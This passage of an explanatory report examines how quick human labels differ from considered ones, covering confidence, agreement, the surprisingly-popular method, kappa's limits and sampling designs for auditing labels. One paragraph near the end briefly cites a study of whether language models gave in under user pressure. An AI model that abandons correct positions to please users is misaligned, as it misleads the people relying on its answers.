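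On the evidence view, a label is information about something outside the designers' control. If an annotator prefers a warm answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a pharmacist who checks the dose has better evidence and should prevail. But if the question is whether a phrase offends a particular community, the relevant fact is what its members think, and an outside expert's long reflection doesn't outweigh their reactions. Even then, the members' first reactions may differ from their settled views, and developers must decide which to measure.

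On the authority view, a representative group of annotators, like a legislature, has some right to decide how the system behaves. Coyne recommends this view for politically controversial questions, such as when a chatbot should refuse to take a side. A single annotator has no such authority, and the group's discretion may have limits. But designers can't discard the group's decision just because they have thought about the question longer. If they worry that the group decided too hastily, the natural remedy is to give it more information and time, as a deliberative poll does, and accept the new decision.

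One objection is that annotators work for the designers and so can't have authority over them. Coyne replies that a company could commit to accepting a panel's decisions, just as governments create independent agencies that can supervise them. Ghafouri and colleagues' findings raise a more practical difficulty, because the designers have no settled decision to respect if someone rates the same exchange 10 on one occasion and 100 on another.

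These views also affect whether to filter out outlying ratings. Filtering makes sense if annotators are meant to reproduce the designers' judgment or establish a fact. It defeats the purpose if they are meant to represent the public, because the outliers may reflect a minority's views. Coyne therefore recommends asking about accuracy, style and offensiveness separately and treating each set of labels differently. A single question about which answer is better mixes them, so when an annotator reverses their choice after careful thought, the developer can't tell whether the first label was a mistake or a preference that should be respected.

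## Whether quick judgments reveal which cases need more thought

Considered judgments cost too much to collect for every item, so developers need a way to decide which quick answers to check. On difficult items, the people giving quick answers might feel unsure, disagree with one another, slow down, or expect other people to answer differently. These signs are easy to record, but they help only if they appear on the items where quick answers are wrong.

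### Confidence

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, gave 41 psychology students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each. For each question, the students chose an answer and estimated the chance it was right, from 50 percent (a guess) to 100 percent. Koriat deliberately included misleading questions, then sorted all 105 questions by how the students had answered. A question was "consensually correct" if at least 28 students chose the right answer and "consensually wrong" if at least 28 chose the wrong one. The consensually wrong questions are counterintuitive, and most of the 57 that fit neither group are probably hard.

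| Type of question | Questions | Right answers (%) | Average confidence (%) | More confident answer is the right one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensually correct | 35 | 81 | 78 | 74 |
| Neither | 57 | 53 | 65 | 52 |
| Consensually wrong | 13 | 23 | 69 | 38 |

The last column, converted from Koriat's correlations, compares a student's confidence in a right answer with the same student's confidence in a wrong one, ignoring ties. Confidence was a good indicator of whether an answer was right on the questions that most students got right, but it was almost no help on the hard ones. On the counterintuitive questions, students tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The more knowledgeable half of the students showed the same pattern.

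Average confidence was still 9 points lower on the counterintuitive questions than on the consensually correct ones, but the students also agreed less on the counterintuitive ones, which may explain the gap. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, removed this difference in agreement by matching 62 questions of each kind for how strongly people favoured one answer. The 120 participants got 69 percent of the consensually correct questions right and 31 percent of the counterintuitive ones, but their average confidence was 70 percent on both. Confidence was lowest on questions that split people evenly and rose with agreement, whether the majority was right or wrong.

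One question in these experiments was whether Toronto or Venice is farther north. Venice is, but Canada's cold winters suggest Toronto. Koriat proposes in *The self-consistency model of subjective confidence* that people call to mind a few considerations from a pool they largely share, and feel confident when those considerations agree. Suppose that 70 percent of the pool favours Toronto, and that each person thinks of three considerations and follows the majority. About 78 percent of people will then choose Toronto, and all three considerations will agree for 44 percent of them, compared with only 13 percent of those who correctly choose Venice.

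Confidence is more useful in ordinary conditions than these figures suggest, because Koriat deliberately sought out misleading questions. When Koriat picked pairs of European countries at random and asked which had the larger area or population, participants got about 79 percent right. But misleading questions also occur when nobody selects for them. In another experiment, participants predicted which of two options most others would prefer. On 10 of the 60 items, most participants predicted wrongly, and on those items people were again more confident when they were wrong.

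Giving confident people more influence makes errors worse when most people share the same wrong answer. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, found that following the more confident of two people was more accurate than following the better of the two on questions most people get right, but lowered accuracy on questions most people get wrong. In Bago and De Neys's two-response experiments, people were less confident in first answers that they later changed, but they never changed most of their wrong first answers to the misleading problems.

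### Agreement

Disagreement between labellers has a similar limitation, because the votes on a yes-or-no question split the same way whether 20 or 80 percent of people answer correctly. Suppose a developer collects five independent answers and sends the item to an expert unless all five agree. The expert would see 94 percent of the items on which people are guessing. They would see 67 percent of the items that 20 percent of people get right, and the same share of those that 80 percent get right. They would see only 23 percent of the items that 5 percent of people get right.

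Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance for Biomedical Information Extraction*, measured how well agreement reveals difficulty. Online workers had marked the words in summaries of medical trials that described the participants, treatments and outcomes. The researchers scored each sentence's difficulty by how badly the workers' marks matched a reference answer. This score correlated only weakly with agreement among the workers (0.34 for participants, 0.30 for treatments and 0.31 for outcomes), so agreement accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in difficulty.

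The true link between workers' agreement and difficulty is probably stronger. Experts had marked only 191 of the summaries, so the reference answers for the 4,741 used in this calculation came from a model trained on the workers' own labels. Where the researchers could check, difficulty scores based on the model correlated at 0.57 to 0.71 with scores based on the experts. If the model's errors were unrelated to how much the workers agreed, the correlations between agreement and true difficulty would be about 0.4 to 0.6, which would still leave most of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

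Workers can agree on a wrong answer here by overlooking the same thing. What they marked was usually right, but they missed much of what the experts marked. On many sentences, the model marked a phrase that no worker did. Some of those phrases were the model's mistakes, and others were medical terms a layperson wouldn't recognise.

Yang and colleagues also gave sentences different weights when training a system to find the three kinds of information. Weights based on predicted difficulty raised the system's score by between 2.8 and 4.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with between 0.2 and 1.7 points for weights based on predicted agreement.

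### Speed and reading habits

Websites can record how long people take to answer without asking them anything extra. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The median time per label was almost the same whether all three students agreed on a tweet, only two did, or none did.

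Students disagreed over whether a tweet was negative or neutral more than three times as often as they disagreed over any other pair of labels. The researchers think many of these tweets are ambiguous because Setswana political comment is often indirect or ironic. If they are right, the students labelled contested tweets about as fast as clear ones.

Agreement depended much more on when the students worked. Corrected for chance, it was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on tweets where the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Long gaps were most common in the later batches, when the students had tests and deadlines and two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, so the lower agreement doesn't show that those tweets were harder. The students may also have been working side by side when they labelled 901 tweets within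 the same minute, which could have raised their agreement. Some disagreement therefore probably came from tired or distracted labellers, and sending those tweets to an expert would fix the labels without revealing anything about how hard the tweets were.

How people spend their time on a judgment may be more informative than how long they take. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare chatbot answers on a screen that blurred the text except where they pointed the mouse. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. Those who agreed with one another were more likely to have returned to text they had already read. Those who disagreed were more likely to have switched back and forth between the two answers, and they read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word versus 315).

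These differences are too small to show which individual items need more thought. Judging by the published test result, if we picked one agreeing and one disagreeing pair of people at random, the disagreeing pair would be slower no more than about 53 percent of the time. Rereading is also an ambiguous sign of care, since people most often returned to the answer they went on to choose, perhaps just to confirm it. They tended to skip the ends of answers, especially of the one they rejected, so they could miss a mistake in the last paragraph and never hesitate over it.

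Speed, like confidence, is misleading on counterintuitive questions, and for the same reason. In Koriat's 2008 experiment, right answers came faster than wrong ones on questions that most people answered correctly, but slower on questions that most people answered incorrectly. Across all 105 questions, speed was almost unrelated to accuracy.

### What people expect others to answer

People usually don't notice when they get a counterintuitive problem wrong, but those who get it right often know that others won't. In *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, Mata, Ferreira and Sherman gave students the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones, then asked what most other people had answered. Among students who gave the tempting wrong answer to all three, at least 96 percent on each problem thought most others had given it too. Among those who solved all three, 62 to 86 percent,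 depending on the problem, realised that most others had given the tempting answer. This range is rough because only 14 students solved all three.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduces a voting method that uses this kind of knowledge. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

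The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. In an idealised version, everyone knows that 20 in 21 people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 2 in 3 would say yes even if it weren't, because the city is large and famous. Before searching their own memory, people put the odds that it is the capital at 7 to 5.

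Someone who remembers it as the capital updates these odds to 7 × 20/21 against 5 × 2/3, or 2 to 1, and is 67 percent confident that the answer is yes. They expect 86 percent to vote yes, two-thirds of the way from 67 to 95 percent. Someone who remembers otherwise is 83 percent confident that the answer is no, and expects 71 percent to vote yes. The average prediction is 81 percent, but only 67 percent say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

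The table compares this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. For that question, people start out thinking yes is less likely, and they expect 67 percent to vote yes if Columbia is the capital and 17 percent if it isn't.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes vote | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
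| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Because the two questions have identical votes and confidence but opposite right answers, no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. Real people behaved somewhat like the idealised ones. In an interview that RetailWire reports, McCoy said that about a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered no, compared with a predicted share of 23 percent.

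With such well-informed predictions, the method would get the Philadelphia question right even with only five people, unless all five said yes. It would therefore succeed 87 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a majority vote.

The method makes two main assumptions. An answer must attract more votes when it is true than it would if it were false, which requires at least some people to have real evidence. People must also have a fair idea of how others would vote in each case. The method finds the answer that best fits the crowd's evidence, so it can still be wrong when that evidence is misleading.

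Prelec and colleagues tested it on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and artwork prices. It made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting overall and 48 percent fewer on state capitals. On the 290 items for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24 percent fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. This is the best evidence that quick answers can reveal counterintuitive items.

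The result on trivia was much weaker, at 14 percent fewer errors. The researchers had chosen those questions so that the majority got about half of them wrong in pilot tests. If the majority did equally badly in the main survey, the method still got about 43 percent wrong. The trivia study was the only one to use paid online workers, who label much AI training data. On 81 percent of the questions, their average prediction of others' answers was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 22 percent of items in the other studies. The economist Aurélien Baillon points out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that if people have no idea what others think and predict an even split, the method just picks the majority's answer.

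In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the method on future events. They counted the people who scored highest on a quiz about the subject as experts.

| Predictions | Majority vote right (%) | Surprisingly popular answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9 | 51.4 |
| Football, experts only | 59.0 | 60.2 |
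| US elections, all online workers | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| US elections, experts only | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9 | 67.3 |

The gains are small and appear mainly among experts. In an earlier football study that Rutchick and colleagues describe, the method did worse than the majority. It may be poorly suited to sports results because it relies on an informed minority, such as the people in a large group who know the capital of Pennsylvania. No such minority exists for a game that hasn't been played yet, since nobody knows who will win.

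Theorists have also found limits to the method. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, argue that it works only when information is spread among people in a narrow range of ways, and propose an alternative. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that the guarantee of finding the right answer applies to very large crowds. For small groups whose members differ in what they know, *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) proves that some error is unavoidable even with predictions about others, and that in some cases the predictions don't help at all. The small-group result is relevant to developers, who often collect only three to five labels per item.

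### Choosing which items to check

Low confidence and split votes are both most common when people are guessing, so they are reasonable ways to find hard items. Votes also split on contested items, however, and the split alone doesn't show whether an item is hard or contested. Asking people how they expect others to answer might help. On a contested item, people on both sides may know that plenty of others disagree, while on a counterintuitive one, Mata and colleagues' results suggest that mainly the minority knows this. *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset about rumours on social media, has a confidence scale with an option for annotators who are "pretty sure" of a label but think others may well choose a different one. Researchers could test whether people on both sides of a contested item choose that option.

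However, the surprisingly popular answer shouldn't settle a contested item. If people predict on average that 25 percent will find a joke offensive and 40 percent do, they have underestimated how many others take offence, but the joke is still not offensive to the other 60 percent.

Counterintuitive items are the hardest to find. Predictions can expose them when a minority knows the answer and knows it is a minority. If almost nobody in the group knows the answer, as may happen when untrained workers label medical text, the item will look easy by all these measures. The only way to find such errors is to check a random sample of the answers nobody doubted. If 3 percent of those answers are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error.

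Yang and colleagues used the errors that such checks reveal to train a model to predict a sentence's difficulty from its text alone. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.62 with their difficulty scores, compared with about 0.3 for workers' agreement. Some of that advantage may come from predicting mistakes in the model-made reference answers. Still, a system trained on both expert and crowd labels did better when experts labelled the summaries predicted to be difficult than when they labelled a random selection.

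## What an average agreement figure hides

Developers often sum up the quality of quick labels in one number, the share that match more careful ones. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, compared an AI judge's verdicts on 300 answers with human labels. The judge matched the human labels on 92.67 percent of answers and differed on 22, which the paper describes as a sign of reliable alignment with people. The answers came from six groups of 50, and the average would be the same if all 22 differences were in one group, where the judge would have matched the human labels only 56 percent of the time.

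### How the average is made up

The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average: the sum of s × d over all item types, where s is a type's share of the items and d is how often quick and considered answers to that type differ. The table shows an invented dataset of 1,000 items.

| Type of item | Items | Disagreement rate (%) | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 2 | 18 |
| Hard | 60 | 30 | 18 |
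| Counterintuitive | 20 | 70 | 14 |
| Contested | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 6 | 60 |

Overall agreement is 94 percent, but it is only 58 percent on the 100 items that aren't easy. Those items account for 42 of the 60 disagreements. The other 18 are on easy items, so a developer who checked only the items that aren't easy would miss nearly a third.

Halving the disagreements on easy items would raise overall agreement to 94.9 percent and leave the other 100 items unchanged. Halving them on counterintuitive items would raise it only to 94.7 percent. A team that wants higher overall agreement therefore has more reason to work on slips on easy items than on counterintuitive questions.

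Agreement can also rise when no label has improved. Adding another 1,000 easy items would raise it to 96 percent. If the considered judges gave the same wrong answer as the quick ones on every counterintuitive item, the 14 disagreements there would disappear and agreement would rise to 95.4 percent.

Krause and colleagues' eye photographs show a similar pattern in real data. The specialists' majority vote matched their final consensus on 93.8 percent of all photographs, but on only 69 percent of those with disease according to the consensus. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes the same problem in medical AI, where a single label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different. It found performance differences of up to 20 percent on medically important subgroups.

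### Why kappa doesn't solve the problem

Cohen's kappa rescales agreement to correct for chance, but it still averages over all the items. It is (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the items in the example are yes-or-no questions and half the answers are yes for every type of item. Chance agreement is then 50 percent and overall kappa is 0.88, which most researchers would consider excellent, but kappa is 0.96 on the easy items and 0.16 on the other 100.

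Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If only 5 percent of the quick and considered answers are yes, chance agreement is 90.5 percent, and the same 60 disagreements give a kappa of 0.37. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) calls this the kappa paradox. One alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and is steadier when one answer is rare. It would be 0.88 in the first case and 0.93 in the second. But AC1 is also a single figure, so it doesn't show which items people disagreed on.

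In their coin-flip model, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman show that kappa roughly equals the share of easy items. A kappa of 0.88 would suggest that about 12 percent of items are hard, close to the 10 percent in the example. But if labellers share a tempting wrong answer, more items are hard than kappa suggests.

Even in this model, a high kappa is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable labels. With two annotators, we could be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the agreed labels were free of coin flips only if they disagreed on no more than 33 of 1,000 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93. Five annotators who agreed unanimously on 660 items would meet the same standard for those items, although their kappa over the whole dataset would probably be only about 0.64.

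Reidsma and Carletta show in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that machine learning can cope with low agreement as long as the disagreements look random. If the disagreements follow a pattern, as they can when labellers share habits, a model can learn the pattern and score well by reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

It is often more useful to look at where people disagree than at an average agreement figure. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether language models had held their position under pressure, given in partly or given in completely. On whether a model had given in at all, kappa was only 0.395 between two people and between 0.405 and 0.469 between people and the judge. The low agreement with the judge doesn't by itself show that the judge was poor, because most of the disagreements were about partial capitulation and people had just as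 much trouble agreeing with each other. The comparison between people used only 30 answers, so its kappa is imprecise.

### Weighting by stakes

An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, although some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a mistake on any of the 100 difficult items does ten times as much harm as one on an easy item. The 60 disagreements then account for 438 of a possible 1,900 units of harm, so agreement weighted by harm is about 77 percent. Halving the disagreements on easy items would raise that figure by only half a point.

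High-stakes items aren't always difficult. If ten of the easy items concerned drug doses, and a mistake on one did 100 times as much harm as a mistake on any other easy item, those ten would account for more expected harm than the other 890 easy items combined. Different users may reasonably choose different weights, so a weighted figure should appear alongside the unweighted rates.

Weighted kappa doesn't serve this purpose, because its weights depend on how far apart two answers are, not on how much the item matters.

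### Checking only the disputed items

To save money, a developer might have two people label each item and send it to an expert only if they disagree. Suppose each labeller has an independent 70 percent chance of being wrong on a counterintuitive yes-or-no item. They are both right 9 percent of the time and disagree 42 percent of the time. The other 49 percent of the time they are both wrong, and because they agree, the expert never sees the item. Even if the expert is always right, nearly half of the final labels for such items are wrong.

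This procedure also makes the labellers look more accurate than they are. In 21 percent of cases the first labeller is wrong and the second is right, and these are the only cases in which the expert catches the first labeller's mistake. Someone who assumed that all the agreed labels were correct would put the first labeller's error rate at 21 percent instead of 70.

This problem also arises in discrepant analysis, a method medical researchers use to evaluate a new test when the established one is imperfect. They give both tests to everyone, use a better test only on people whose two results differ, and then correct the established test's results. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, explained the flaw in 2007 guidance with an invented example of 220 people.

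The new and established tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9 percent. An accurate third test shows that the new test was right about eight of the other nine. Correcting the established test's results for those eight raises the apparent agreement to 219 people, or 99.5 percent. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people they agreed on, including six who were ill. The new test therefore made eight mistakes, and discrepant analysis found just one because it rechecks only the disagreements.

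The bias is larger for sensitivity, the share of ill people whom a test detects. The new test's sensitivity is 97.8 percent when calculated from the corrected table, but the true figure is 86.3 percent. The FDA notes that even settling the disputes by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement, because the method can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. With nine disputes, coin flips would raise the apparent agreement to about 98 percent on average.

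Critics had made similar arguments before, including Hadgu (2000) in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*. Defenders can reply that the uncorrected figures are biased too, because the established test makes mistakes. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, accept that either set of figures may be closer to the truth. But researchers can't tell which without checking some of the cases where the tests agreed.

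Hawkins and colleagues show how to do this with fewer accurate tests. In their invented example, two tests agree on 2,200 specimens and disagree on 800. Researchers run an accurate third test on 200 random specimens from each of the four combinations of results, then weight each group by its full size. They find that 15 percent of the specimens negative on both tests came from people with the disease. With these 800 accurate tests, they can estimate the new test's sensitivity as precisely as they could with about 1,450 on specimens chosen without using the first two results.

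Some researchers still report corrected figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 results on which the tests differed, left 34 unresolved, and reported that agreement on positive results had "improved to 95.3%". *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated discrepancies but didn't use the findings to recalculate the test's performance.

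Audits of machine-learning datasets run the same risk when they check only labels that differ from a model's predictions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines objects in images, found that such audits underestimate severe bias if the model has learned it from the labels, because the model's predictions then share the bias.

### Scoring AI against each person's opinion

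Majority labels can also hide disagreement when developers use them to test an AI system. If six of ten people call a comment toxic, a classifier that also calls it toxic gets full credit, although four of the ten disagree. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring classifiers against each person's stable opinion instead.

To separate opinions from slips, they first defined a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they could judge the item repeatedly without remembering earlier answers. If each answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the primary label with probability p, two answers from the same person differ from each other with probability r = 2p(1 − p). Researchers can measure r by asking people twice, then calculate p as (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.

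Few people judge the same item many times, so Gordon and colleagues grouped items by how divided the labellers were. In a dataset of 1.8 million online comments, about 100,000 of the labels were repeats. On comments that roughly 60 percent of people called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29 percent of the time, which implies that a label has about an 18 percent chance (p) of differing from the person's stable opinion. Correcting for these slips with the formula (0.60 − p)/(1 − 2p) raises the estimated share whose stable opinion is "toxic" to about 65 percent. Finally, the researchers drew new test labels from these estimated opinions and scored the classifier against them.

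A trained classifier was scored on how well it ranked toxic comments above others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against individual opinions. Because people disagreed with one another, even a hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority would have scored only 0.734 against individual opinions, so a better model could hardly have improved on 0.726.

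The same imaginary classifier's accuracy was 62.6 percent on the credibility of news articles, 79.5 percent on adult content on web pages, 91.1 percent on the small photographs in CIFAR-10H, and 99.7 percent on the meanings of ambiguous words. Opinions differed most on the kinds of question most likely to be contested, as the clustering claim would suggest.

The exact scores are uncertain. A second way of estimating slips, which predicted each person's answers from those of similar people, raised the imaginary classifier's score on toxic comments from 0.734 to 0.806. When Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, it moved accuracy only about 27 percent of the way from the raw figure to the one based on people's most common answers.

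A primary label is also not a considered judgment, because if someone falls for the same misleading item every time, the method counts the mistake as their stable opinion. It removes occasional slips but keeps errors that people share. The lower scores measure how many people would disagree with a classifier's decisions, not how many of those decisions are wrong.

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that trying to remove disagreement from datasets is likely to conceal its causes. *Beyond correlation* (2024) groups items by how uncertain people were about them, then compares human and machine labels within each group, because one overall correlation can hide important differences.

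*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) addresses a limitation that Gordon and colleagues had acknowledged, that someone might accept more than one answer. If people must choose one label and split evenly, they might all accept either label, or each half might reject the other's choice. Either label would satisfy everyone in the first case but upset half of them in the second. Asking people to mark every label they would accept distinguishes the two cases.

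### A sounder way to measure disagreement

The simplest sound way to measure how often quick and considered judgments agree is to draw a random sample of all the items, including those on which quick labellers agreed, and collect a considered judgment of each. The careful judges shouldn't see the quick labels, which might influence them. This gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, but the sample will contain few items of any rare type.

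Developers can get more of these items by oversampling ones they suspect are difficult, such as those quick labellers were unsure about, and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the image-sharing company Pinterest. The system estimates the share of views that go to posts that break the rules, so widely seen posts count for more.

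Each day, the system selects a sample of posts. Every post has some chance of selection, but the chance is higher for posts that have many views or that another model scores as risky. An AI model labels the selected posts, and the researchers check its labels against human ones. They then divide each post's contribution by its chance of selection, so that oversampling risky posts doesn't inflate the estimate. The risk score affects only which posts the system selects, not how the AI model labels them.

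The next table applies the same principle to an invented dataset of 10,000 items, in which warning signs flag 1,000 as suspicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the dataset | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Items given a considered judgment | 200 | 200 |
| Disagreements found | 60 | 4 |
| Items that each checked item represents | 5 | 45 |
| Estimated disagreements in the dataset | 300 | 180 |

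The raw disagreement rate among the checked items is 16 percent, but the weighted estimate is 480 disagreements in 10,000 items, or 4.8 percent. Its margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, only slightly better than the 2.1 for a simple random sample of 400. The main benefit is that the sample includes 200 flagged items, whereas a random sample would include only about 40.

Careful judges make mistakes too, and these matter most where disagreements are rare. Mistakes on 1 percent of the unflagged items could alone explain about half of the 180 disagreements estimated among those items. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about rare violations. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the reported violations are false. Carefully judging a random part of the sample a second time would help measure such mistakes.

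Developers should then report results separately for each type of item. They can identify counterintuitive items only after the careful judgment, when they know the right answer and can count the wrong quick answers. They should use one group's quick answers to sort the items and a different group to measure disagreement. The sorting group needs to be large enough that guessing rarely makes a hard item look counterintuitive. If people are only guessing on a yes-or-no item, at least four out of five will be wrong 19 percent of the time, but at least 16 out of 20 will be wrong only 0.6 percent of the time.

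Suppose a developer expects disagreement on about 70 percent of counterintuitive items and wants to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The developer needs 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3/0.1², or 81, counterintuitive items. If these make up 2 percent of the dataset, a random sample would need about 4,050 items to include 81 of them. At ten minutes each, the considered judgments would take 675 hours. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 counterintuitive items, giving a margin of error of about 20 points.

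If 20 percent of flagged items were counterintuitive, checking 405 flagged items would be enough and would take about 68 hours. But the result would describe only flagged counterintuitive items, so a sample of unflagged items is still necessary. Even if 300 sampled items contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1 percent, or 90 of the 9,000 items.

For contested items, developers should report the distribution of answers, because the disagreement rate can be misleading. Suppose 70 of 100 people giving quick answers find a joke offensive, compared with 60 of 100 people who have thought about it carefully. A randomly chosen quick answer and considered answer will differ 46 percent of the time, and two considered answers will differ 48 percent of the time. From these rates alone, careful thought would seem to have made no difference, although the share who found the joke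 offensive was 10 points lower in the considered group. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 13 points, so a larger sample would be needed to show that opinion had shifted.
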